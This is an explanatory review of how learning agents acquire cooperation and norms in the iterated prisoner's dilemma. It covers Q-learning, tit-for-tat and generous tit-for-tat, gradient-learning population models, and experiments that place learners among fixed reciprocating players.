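# Learning cooperation in artificial societies: established norms, unfamiliar agents and the spread of behavioural types

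## The question and the concepts it needs

Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies programs learning alongside one another. Part of this research examines what a learning agent (a program that changes its behaviour in response to rewards or feedback) does when it joins a group whose members already behave in settled ways. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts work in a care home. The staff and residents have unwritten expectations about where to walk in the common room, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. The robot has to work out these rules from what people do and what they object to. If it succeeds and its operator then moves it to a second home with different residents and habits, what it learned in the first home may help it, hinder it or make no difference.

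Cases like this raise three questions. How does a learning agent respond to group dynamics it has never encountered? How do a group's social norms shape what the agent learns? And how do behavioural types become established when everyone in a population is learning at once? A behavioural type is a recognisable rule of conduct, such as "always defect" or "return cooperation for cooperation".

Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018) posed the questions in this form in *Learning through probing*. Most work at the time trained and tested the same agents together in a closed environment. They asked what happens when an agent enters an unfamiliar environment with its own dynamics, "like a society with established social norms", and whether the surroundings alone could steer the agent's behaviour while its objective stayed the same. In their small experiment, two learners came to cooperate in a repeated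 game after a couple of players with fixed, reciprocating strategies joined them. How much that result means depends on the game, the learning method and how one defines a norm.

### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Anastassacos and Musolesi used the customary payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
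|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the behaviour that earns it the most, given what its partners do. In a single round, defection is the best response whatever the partner does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which every player's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, while mutual cooperation would earn each of them 3.

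The question of learning goes back to the beginnings of the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation wondered whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium, so in early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row.

Repetition changes what pays. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the same two players meet round after round, and each can react to what the other did before. The best-known strategy for it is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's previous move. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates collects 60 points. A player who always defects takes 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nineteen, for a total of 24. Alternating between defection and cooperation yields 50.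 (A player who knew which round was the last could defect there and get 62, which is one reason why tournament organisers hide the length of the match.)

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants in the second had seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since slipped. In the closest replication, held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, it came fourteenth out of fifty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that success depends on which other strategies are playing. Payoffs also affect how much players cooperate. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* cites an older comparison by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, in which cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven versions of the dilemma that differed only in their payoffs. Nearly everything learned from the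 5, 3, 1, 0 matrix might therefore not hold for other payoffs.

Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the quarrel goes on until another accident ends it. In a long match even a tiny error rate drags both players down to an average of 2.25 points per round, what they would get by tossing coins. Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by sometimes forgiving a defection. How often it can afford to forgive follows from the payoffs. Against a partner who forgives with probability q, a player who slips in one defection gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and in the next round loses 3 points with probability 1 − q. The two balance at q = 1/3, and a more forgiving player invites exploitation. The general formula, which Per Molander published in 1985, is

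q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) },

where T, R, P and S stand for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The second term, here 1/2, is the point at which a player who always defects would earn as much as the cooperators do. The encyclopedia entry prints 25% for these payoffs, which contradicts the formula it quotes. One third is right, and Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give the same figure for the strategy that won a well-known computer experiment by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992.

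*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes a player by two probabilities: reciprocity, the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and forgiveness, the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Each of these strategies can be written as a pair (reciprocity, forgiveness). Always-defect is (0, 0), always-cooperate is (1, 1), tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and generous tit-for-tat, with the payoffs above, is (1, 1/3). A behavioural type is then a pair of probabilities, which a player changes as it learns.

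We cannot predict where that movement ends from equilibrium analysis, because repeated play has many equilibria. Two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium. If the future matters enough to the players, two tit-for-tat players are also in one, and by the folk theorem, for every fraction from 0 to 1, some equilibrium has the players cooperating in that fraction of rounds. Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on how its members learn.

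### Q-learning and the moving target

In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that have paid. Q-learning, the method that Anastassacos and Musolesi used for their newcomers, does this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

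Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket is the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks at random so that it can learn about the alternatives.

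Take a learner whose only partner plays tit-for-tat. Let the situation be the pair of moves from the previous round, and let γ be 0.9. Cooperation without end is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which sums to 30. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, so that move is all that matters, and with enough practice the estimates settle here:

| Agent's own last move | Value of cooperating now | Value of defecting now |
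|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 30 | 29.3 |
| Defected | 27 | 25.3 |

Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once earns 5 immediately and 0 in the next round before cooperation resumes, slightly less in total than if it had kept cooperating. If the discount factor γ is below two thirds, the later loss counts too little to outweigh the immediate gain, and the agent learns to defect.

The standard guarantee that such estimates converge on the right values assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps having the same consequences on average. Tit-for-tat satisfies this assumption because its rule never changes, even though it reacts to the agent, so a lone learner among tit-for-tat players faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Another learner breaks the assumption because its rule can change. Suppose the partner above switches to permanent defection. Cooperating is now worth 9 and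 defecting 10, whatever the previous moves were, but the agent's table still has 30 and 29.3. With α at 0.1, the first defection lowers the estimate for cooperating from 30 to 29.7, which is still above 29.3, so the agent cooperates again.

Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change even when the environment and the agent's own behaviour do not, because the other agents have updated their behaviour. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a "moving target problem" in which old experience becomes outdated as the other agents change, so agents need many more interactions to learn anything reliable.

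One response is Nash Q-learning, which *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits to Junling Hu and Michael Wellman. The agent works out a Nash equilibrium for each situation and updates its estimates on the assumption that everyone will play it. Other methods try to predict the partner's next move. Anastassacos and Musolesi object that both kinds of method take the partner's current behaviour as given and ignore how the agent's own learning will change it. This is a problem in this game because the best response to a partner drifting towards defection is to defect, which gives the partner more reason to defect too.

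### Two meanings of "norm"

Anastassacos and Musolesi use "norm" to mean a stable pattern of behaviour. They would call a few programs that play tit-for-tat and never change strategy a society with a social norm. Other work on learning agents uses the word in much the same way. *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies* (2015), for instance, treats norms as social conventions that agents reach through reinforcement learning.

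Li and colleagues use a stronger definition, in which a norm is a public classification of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, backed by sanctions, meaning visible penalties or signs of disapproval that follow a violation. Agents can still do what the norm forbids. A newcomer in their simulated café, for example, can ignore the local way of queuing and finish its errand, but it is publicly marked for the violation. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that the content of such norms can be quite arbitrary, as with dress codes and greeting rituals. It is also often hard to tell from the sanction which rule the offender broke, as when people go quiet or stop replying.

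Philosophers have long had reasons to distinguish social norms from common behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does, but nobody does because others do. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the entry sets out, people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. A norm can exist even where no one can see the behaviour it prescribes. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik went out alone to avoid sharing their prey. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found no norm, yet a norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone.

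A group of tit-for-tat players falls somewhere in between. Its members answer a defection by defecting in return, which works like a sanction on the defector. But a tit-for-tat player has no concept of an offence. It reacts only to what its own partner did to it, so it ignores defections against third parties and retaliates just as readily against a player who was itself retaliating. A newcomer can also do well in such a group by responding to its payoffs, without working out any rule. In a community that enforces only some of its habits, the newcomer has to work out which ones are enforced. The language-model agents that Wynn and colleagues tested tended to copy enforced and unenforced habits alike.

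### Learning in a society and meeting strangers

Success inside a group is weak evidence of success outside it. The agent in the second table has learned to cooperate after every possible round, even when its partner defected. This works among tit-for-tat players, because they defect only in response to the agent's own defection, and cooperating is the quickest way back to 3 points a round. But it makes the agent an unconditional cooperator. If its table is frozen and it plays 20 rounds with a stranger that always defects, it scores 0, where tit-for-tat would score 19. Adapting better to its society has made it more vulnerable to such strangers. An observer could not have seen this in its record, because unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players behave identically as long as nobody defects.

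Two tests are often confused. The first places an agent in a group with settled habits and measures what it learns there. The second removes the trained agent from that group and pairs it with partners it never met during training. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of their team's work at DeepMind, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) put coordination with held-out partners, such as independently trained agents or humans, and adaptation to norms under separate headings. Anastassacos and Musolesi ran only the first test on their small societies, where newcomers learned among tit-for-tat players.

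An agent should carry a method for learning norms from one group to the next, because the norms themselves may differ. The care robot's knowledge of one snack queue, for example, is of no use in a home that queues differently. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) builds such a method on the single assumption that most members of a group comply with some shared set of norms, whatever those norms are. A new agent that starts from this assumption can infer the norms from the compliance and violations it observes. Normative competence is the general name for the ability to infer a group's norms from behaviour and sanctions, and to act on them.

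The evidence comes from mathematical models of populations of learners, repeated games between learners and fixed strategies, and tests with held-out partners or hidden norms. Since the arrival of large language models, it also comes from games between language-model agents and from long-running simulated societies. Many of these agents adapt through in-context learning, which means they respond to the history so far while the model's parameters stay the same.

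## Mathematical models of how behavioural types take hold among learners

The oldest models of how behavioural types spread involve very little learning, since no individual works out a better strategy. A population starts with a mix of strategies, its members play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and strategies that earn more points gain a larger share of the next generation. Biologists interpret this as natural selection, while social scientists interpret it as imitation of whoever is doing well.

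### Imitation

Nowak and Sigmund ran the best-known simulations of this kind, which Discover's *Forgiveness Math* describes. They filled a population with 100 reactive strategies chosen at random, and at first the generous strategies won every time. Then Nowak discovered that his home-made random number generator was biased and had produced some strategies, including tit-for-tat, too often. With a proper generator, always-defect consistently took over. After two weeks, they found by chance that the outcome flipped if tit-for-tat made up as little as 1% of the starting population.

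In those runs defectors first do well by exploiting unconditional cooperators, and for about 100 generations tit-for-tat survives only in small numbers. Once the unconditional cooperators have nearly gone, defectors mostly meet each other and score 1 point a round, while tit-for-tat players score more among themselves. Tit-for-tat then spreads, but it keeps losing points because of accidental defections, and by about generation 300 generous tit-for-tat has replaced it. Sigmund compared tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation possible and then dies out, to a police force that is good to have but not to belong to.

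Copying cannot produce a strategy that nobody in the population uses, which is why the missing 1% mattered so much. Modellers therefore add mutation, in which a member occasionally switches to a randomly chosen strategy. Lorens Imhof and Nowak did this in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity* (2010). Everyone in their population plays the same strategy until a single mutant appears with another. Imhof and Nowak calculate the mutant's chance of taking over, let it take over with that probability or else die out, and then introduce the next mutant. Repeating this many times gives the share of time the population spends at each strategy.

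A population with mutation never settles on one type. In Wolfe and Plotkin's summary of these results, tit-for-tat breaks up a population of defectors, then gives way to more generous players and finally to unconditional cooperators. Nothing then deters defection, so the defectors return and the cycle starts again. Imhof and Nowak also removed particular strategies to see what changed, and found that tit-for-tat was only a weak catalyst for cooperation, whereas always-cooperate was a strong catalyst for defection. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) gives a mathematical account of such cycles, which chance events keep going in a finite population. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) points out that the amount of cooperation over time depends on how long the cooperative periods last compared with the periods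 of defection.

Many of these calculations assume that mutations are so rare that one strategy has usually taken over before the next mutant arrives. Experiments with people suggest that mutations are far more frequent. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that frequent mutation keeps many strategies present at once, and that these mixed communities cooperate more easily. Diversity matters just as much when agents learn for themselves.

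### Gradient learning and the c/b threshold

Wolfe and Plotkin replaced copying with individual learning. Each agent has its own reciprocity, p, and forgiveness, q. After playing everyone in the population, it adjusts both numbers slightly in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest (the gradient). This requires more knowledge than imitation does, because the agent has to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its payoff. But the agent does not account for the changes everyone else is about to make.

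Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the values in the main simulations, mutual cooperation earns each player 0.5 and mutual defection earns nothing. A lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator it exploits gets −0.5. (The familiar payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not fit this scheme. There, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so no single cost c describes the game.)

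Let r = p − q be a player's degree of reciprocity: how much more likely it is to cooperate after its partner's cooperation than after a defection. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, while always-cooperate and always-defect both have r = 0. Over a long match, agent 1's average payoff per round against agent 2 is

π = [ b(q₁r₂ + q₂) − c(q₂r₁ + q₁) ] / (1 − r₁r₂)

The formula is easier to understand by way of how often each player cooperates. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which agent 1 and agent 2 cooperate. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability larger by r₂ after cooperation, so x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Agent 1 receives b whenever agent 2 cooperates and pays c whenever it cooperates itself, which gives it bx₂ − cx₁. Substituting for x₂,

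π = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

Agent 1 controls only x₁. Each extra unit of its own cooperation costs c and brings back br₂ through the partner's response. More cooperation therefore pays if r₂ is greater than c/b, and less cooperation pays if r₂ is smaller. With the values above, the threshold is 0.5. Take two partners on either side of it:

| Partner's p and q | Degree of reciprocity | Agent's payoff | If it always cooperates | If it always defects |
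|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.3x₁ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.3x₁ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Against an agent that tosses a coin every round, both partners would cooperate half the time. They reward opposite behaviour because only the partner with p = 0.9 reacts strongly enough to what the agent does. The direction in which the agent learns is determined by how strongly its partner's cooperation depends on its own actions, and the partner's overall level of cooperation has no effect on it.

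When r₂ is exactly c/b, the agent earns the same whatever it does. Generous tit-for-tat meets this condition. Its forgiveness in this game is 1 − c/b, or one half, which agrees with Molander's formula (the figure of one third applies to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0). A gradient learner that joined a group of only generous tit-for-tat players would have no incentive to change, however uncooperative it was at first, whereas among strict tit-for-tat players it would learn to cooperate.

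### How learning rates decide the outcome

In the main simulations, 2,500 agents start with random values of p and q. Wolfe and Plotkin keep both numbers between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small error rate and stops the first round from affecting long-run payoffs. At every step, each agent plays all the others and a copy of itself, and then all agents update at once. An agent's learning rate determines how far it moves along its gradient. Every agent in one population has a rate of 0.2, while rates in the other are drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 0.39, which gives the same average.

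In both populations, each agent considers only its own payoffs and does not look ahead. The population with equal rates ends in universal defection, with payoffs close to zero. The population with varied rates approaches generous tit-for-tat and earns close to 0.5 per agent per round, almost as much as if everyone always cooperated.

Cooperation declines at first in both populations. When p and q are random, only about one agent in eight has a degree of reciprocity above 0.5, and every agent gains by cooperating less. In the first step, an agent's p and q each fall by at least 0.158 times its learning rate, unless they are already at the minimum. The drop is at least 0.03 for an agent with a rate of 0.2, but the guaranteed drop is only 0.0016 for one with a rate of 0.01. The slowest learners therefore hardly change while the rest of the population moves towards defection.

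The delay helps slow learners keep their reciprocity because reciprocity falls much more slowly than forgiveness once most agents defect. When nearly everyone defects, an agent rarely has any cooperation to respond to, so its reciprocity, p, has almost no effect on its payoff and barely falls. Forgiveness still affects its play in almost every round and lowers its payoff each time. In a population made up wholly of defectors, an agent's forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as its reciprocity. A fast learner that starts with high reciprocity and forgiveness loses much of both early on. A slow learner with the same start changes little until most others are defecting, then loses its forgiveness but keeps most of its reciprocity, which brings it close to tit-for-tat.

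Every simulated population reaches a stage at which no agent forgives and agents differ only in p. Average reciprocity is then higher in the population with equal learning rates. The population with varied rates contains more outright defectors, but it also contains agents with higher p than any in the other population, and these agents determine the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates at this stage. The varied population still reached generous tit-for-tat when given equal, sufficiently low rates, and the equal-rate population still ended in defection when given varied rates. Varied learning rates therefore matter before this stage, because they preserve reciprocity through the collapse.

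A few highly reciprocal agents can matter this much because they have a strong effect on each other. When nobody forgives, a partner with reciprocity s pulls an agent with reciprocity p up or down in proportion to

(bs − c)(s + 1) / (1 − ps)²

if one leaves out the tiny error terms. A pure defector contributes −0.5, whatever the agent's own p. A partner with s = 0.9 contributes about 21 if the agent's own reciprocity is also 0.9, enough to outweigh 42 defectors. To an agent with p = 0.1 the same partner contributes only 0.9, which does not outweigh even two. The agents closest to tit-for-tat therefore start to gain from greater reciprocity long before the defectors do. As they become more reciprocal, they make cooperation worthwhile for agents further down.

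Wolfe and Plotkin proved two results about this stage. The first is that if the total pull is positive even on an agent that always defects, it is positive on everyone and stays positive as the agents move. The whole population then reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps, provided that forgiveness stays at its minimum. In a population of only tit-for-tat players and defectors, for example, the condition on the pull requires slightly more than one third to play tit-for-tat. The second result gives a condition under which everyone's reciprocity must fall until the whole population defects, and it needs no assumption about forgiveness.

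The proof covers defection better than cooperation. Neither simulated population met either condition when it entered the unforgiving stage. The population with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900, after which it was certain to end in defection. The varied population began to forgive again before it had met the condition for tit-for-tat. Wolfe and Plotkin have no formal analysis of its route from there to cooperation, only simulations.

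In that simulation the agents near tit-for-tat begin to forgive at around step 4,600, and by step 5,800 every agent has the maximum reciprocity. Average forgiveness is then about 0.41, so for most agents p − q is still above the threshold of 0.5 and it pays to forgive more. As q rises, p − q falls, and the incentive disappears once p − q reaches 0.5 across the population. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that in a population with maximum reciprocity, nobody has a reason to change their forgiveness if and only if everyone plays generous tit-for-tat. The simulated population approaches this point very slowly. Whenever average forgiveness gets close to one half, a few very forgiving agents find that they can defect with little risk of punishment, and the others become slightly less forgiving in response. When the run ended after 25,000 steps, one of the 2,500 agents was still exploiting the rest in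 this way. Wolfe and Plotkin continued the run with a weighted sample of 125 agents for another ten billion steps, and the sample moved steadily closer to generous tit-for-tat.

#### Recovery after a disturbance

Cooperation in this state is fragile because it lies exactly on the threshold. If every agent becomes slightly more forgiving, every degree of reciprocity drops below 0.5 and everyone gains by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that when agents with equal, moderate learning rates all become more forgiving by the same small amount, they never return to generous tit-for-tat. In a simulation, raising everyone's forgiveness by one part in a million started the decline in cooperation.

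The same shift also disrupted a population with varied learning rates, but slow learners again kept their reciprocity and the population eventually recovered. Wolfe and Plotkin then disturbed 500 populations of each kind by moving a random share of their 250 agents in random directions. All the populations with varied rates recovered full reciprocity, and none of those with equal rates did. No theorem guarantees recovery from these mixed disturbances.

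The advantage of varied learning rates also has limits. Wolfe and Plotkin repeated the experiment with different benefits, costs and spreads of learning rates, in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A wider spread allowed cooperation at somewhat lower ratios of benefit to cost, but at some ratios no spread was enough. In populations of 10, the same settings often led to cooperation in some runs and defection in others, but in populations of 1,000 the settings almost completely determined the outcome. Chance would therefore probably play a large part in a group of five or ten agents.

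### Random encounters and noisy learning

Selfish learners can also reach cooperation without varied learning rates. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, gave all their agents the same rate and varied whom they met. Their agents also follow their gradients, but each adjusts to one partner at a time and has a richer strategy that depends on both players' last moves. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a population of 1,000 agents sorted into permanent pairs ended up with an average payoff only slightly above 1, the value of mutual defection. When the agents could meet anyone and changed partners at random before every learning step, the average first fell and then climbed to 3, the value of full cooperation.

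As in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, most agents drift towards defection, but a few stay close to tit-for-tat and make cooperation worthwhile for their partners. A reciprocator in a permanent pair can lead only its own partner to cooperate, while in a mixed population it eventually meets every other agent.

It is less clear why equal learning rates led to cooperation here and to defection in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Wolfe and Plotkin point to the brief, random encounters. But McAvoy and colleagues also solved an equation for an infinitely large population, in which each strategy follows its average gradient and chance effects cancel out, and the population still came close to full cooperation. The two models also differ in their payoffs and in the size of the learning steps. McAvoy and colleagues mostly drew starting probabilities near 0 or 1, which puts more agents close to tit-for-tat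 at the start. However, their simulations gave similar results with evenly spread starting values, so this cannot be the whole explanation either.

Mixing does not help in every game. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Permanent pairs settle into one arrangement and do nearly as well as possible, while agents who keep changing partners have trouble agreeing on who gives in. Results also depend on the agents' initial strategies. A population in which everyone always defects never leaves that state, however freely it mixes. Two unconditional cooperators who learn from each other end in mutual defection, whereas two tit-for-tat players go on cooperating.

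Randomness in learning can also help cooperation. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random errors to every update, populations with equal learning rates came to play something close to generous tit-for-tat. But even with noisy updates, about 99% of 1,000 isolated pairs still almost stopped cooperating within 1,240 steps.

Pairs do much better in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), which studies two agents that use a close relative of Q-learning and remember both players' moves from the previous round. Three pairs of strategies can be stable in this setting: both players always defect, both cooperate only after a round of mutual cooperation (grim trigger), or both play win-stay, lose-shift. A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates after any round in which the two players made the same move and defects after any other. A pair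 using this strategy can recover from a mistake, because both players cooperate again after one round of mutual defection. A pair playing tit-for-tat is not stable, because a patient Q-learner with a tit-for-tat partner becomes an unconditional cooperator.

When Barfuss and Meylahn removed all sampling noise by letting the agents learn from exact averages, at most 40 to 50% of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When the agents learned from a finite batch of a few thousand rounds, the figure rose to over 80%. They suspect that chance fluctuations move pairs out of defection and grim trigger more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift. Reaching this level took roughly 100,000 rounds, and about a million when the agents updated after every round. An agent that has to get along with a new partner within a few dozen rounds could not rely on this process.

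Much of the contrast with Wolfe and Plotkin's noisy pairs probably comes from the available strategies. A reactive agent ignores its own last move, so it cannot play win-stay, lose-shift.

Equations for imitation can help to predict how learners behave. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of Q-learners across a wide range of payoffs and compared the results with a noisy imitation model in which players choose between grim trigger and defection. In that model, one force pulls a population towards cooperation and another towards defection. Q-learners began to cooperate when the ratio of the two forces approached a critical value, which depends on the discount factor and on how the agents learn and explore. Their cooperation rates also correlated at above 0.8 with those of people in laboratory experiments under similar conditions.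 Schaefer found the link between the ratio and cooperation by exploration and does not derive it, so it could fail for other kinds of learners.

### What the models leave out

The model describes behaviour with only two probabilities. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that evolutionary modellers often restrict the set of strategies to keep the mathematics manageable, and win-stay, lose-shift suggests that much may depend on which strategies they include. Wolfe and Plotkin expect that a larger set could change the decisive unforgiving stage, because it would include extortionate strategies, which give a partner some reason to cooperate while keeping most of the gains. Their agents also know exactly what their gradient is against the whole population, whereas real learners would have to estimate it from a sample of encounters.

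Agents in these models have no names or reputations. An agent applies the same p and q to everyone, and how it treated one partner does not affect how another treats it. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which individuals rely on their own experience of a partner, from indirect reciprocity, in which they also consider the experiences of others. Wolfe and Plotkin's model has only direct reciprocity, so a defector cannot lose future partners through a bad reputation, and a newcomer cannot learn from others whom to trust.

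The agents cannot talk, so they cannot announce a rule, make a promise or explain a defection. They can punish a partner only by ceasing to cooperate, which looks the same as greed or a mistake. A sanction, as Li and colleagues use the term, would mark a particular act as a violation in front of the whole group. Without such sanctions, these models can explain how a population comes to reciprocate but not how it comes to hold that some acts are forbidden.

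## Experiments with learners among fixed norm-keepers

In the gradient-learning models, selfish agents reached cooperation only if some of them happened to stay close to tit-for-tat while the rest defected. An experimenter can remove that element of chance by adding tit-for-tat players that never change. The learners then have to adapt to these fixed players, as a newcomer adapts to a settled group.

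### Two learners and a few tit-for-tat players

Anastassacos and Musolesi ran their society experiment as a side study in a paper mainly about a training method, Learning through Probing. They began with only two Q-learners, then added fixed players one at a time and tracked how the learners' rewards changed. Each agent played 20 rounds with a partner chosen uniformly at random, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each learner used a small neural network instead of a table of estimates and updated it after every match, 500 times in all. It explored at random gradually less as training went on.

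On their own, both learners came to defect, which yields 20 points a match. Adding one tit-for-tat player raised their rewards markedly. With two, the learners consistently cooperated with each other and with the fixed players, and earned the full-cooperation score. Their objective stayed the same throughout. Anastassacos and Musolesi explain that each added tit-for-tat player makes immediate punishment for defection more likely, which raises the learners' estimates of the value of cooperating. Without such players, a learner can gain by defecting while its partner is still exploring, and the partner then learns to defect too.

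Some arithmetic illustrates why the second tit-for-tat player might matter so much. Suppose a learner can only always cooperate or always defect, and plays one match against every other member. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns 60 and defecting earns 24. Against another learner that always cooperates, cooperating earns 60 and defecting earns 100. Against one that always defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 20.

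| Tit-for-tat players | Other learner | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | 60 | 100 |
| 0 | Defects | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | Cooperates | 120 | 124 |
| 1 | Defects | 60 | 44 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 180 | 148 |
| 2 | Defects | 120 | 68 |

Whatever the other learner does, defecting brings a higher reward when there are no tit-for-tat players, and cooperating does when there are two. With one, a learner does slightly better by defecting if the other cooperates (124 to 120) but better by cooperating if the other defects. Two learners limited to these policies would therefore tend towards an unequal arrangement, in which one exploits the other. In Anastassacos and Musolesi's experiments, however, two learners among tit-for-tat players ended with similar rewards. The table is an illustration, not their explanation, and it omits every policy between unconditional cooperation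 and unconditional defection, including tit-for-tat. It suggests that the number of norm-keepers has to grow with the number of learners. By the same arithmetic, a society of ten would need five tit-for-tat players before cooperation brought a higher reward to a learner whose fellow learners all cooperated unconditionally.

Other fixed players were less helpful. Anastassacos and Musolesi's Sneaky strategy defects if its partner cooperated in each of the last three rounds, or has defected more often than it has cooperated. The best response is to alternate between cooperation and defection, which triggers neither rule and earns an average of 4 points a round. A steady cooperator gets 3 points in each of the first three rounds and nothing after that. When Sneaky joined the society, one learner mostly defected, and the other, which had learned some cooperation, earned almost nothing. Two tit-for-tat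 players limited the defection, but one learner still exploited the other, and full cooperation was less reliable than without Sneaky.

Punisher resembles a stricter tit-for-tat. It cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for longer the more often the partner has defected so far. Adding it did not bring cooperation, which surprised Anastassacos and Musolesi. They suggest that the second learner's exploration disturbs what the first one learns, and that Punisher is less consistent than tit-for-tat. In a separate test with 10,000 training episodes against fixed strategies, a Q-learner did learn to cooperate fully with Punisher, scoring 300 points in 100 rounds. Part of the problem may be how long Punisher takes to resume cooperating. Tit-for-tat cooperates again in the round after its partner does, whereas a learner that cooperates during a long punishment gets 0 each time. Learners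 that start with mostly random moves would set off punishment constantly, so they probably could hardly tell Punisher from a plain defector, and 500 short matches may have been too few for them to learn the difference.

Anastassacos and Musolesi also tested Hyper-Q learners, which predict their partner's next move and choose the best response to it. These never learned to cooperate with each other, even when tit-for-tat players were present. Between two learners, good prediction only led to mutual defection sooner, and Hyper-Q learners reached it first. Against fixed strategies, however, Hyper-Q was the strongest method they tested. It averaged 305 points over 100 rounds against Prober, a strategy that tries out its partner before settling on a style of play, while the ordinary Q-learner averaged 167.

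Whether learners left alone defect, the starting point of the experiment, depends on the settings. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports simulations in which Q-learners with no memory of past rounds settled on mutual defection only when the payoff for joint cooperation was low. When that payoff was higher, they cycled irregularly, cooperating until the estimated value of defection overtook that of cooperation, then defecting until low payoffs led them to switch back.

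Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can go from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. The learner needs a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P) and optimistic initial estimates, which the poor returns from mutual defection lower until cooperation looks better. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the ratio is 1, and the discount factor is always below 1, so the proof does not cover the 2018 game. Defecting once against a win-stay, lose-shift partner earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, but more of it comes in the first round, so any discounting makes defecting more profitable.

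### One learner with one teacher

In a randomly paired society, a learner is sometimes paired with other learners, which weakens the norm-keepers' influence. When a learner's only partner is a reciprocating player, that one player is enough to teach it to cooperate, even in games far more complex than the prisoner's dilemma.

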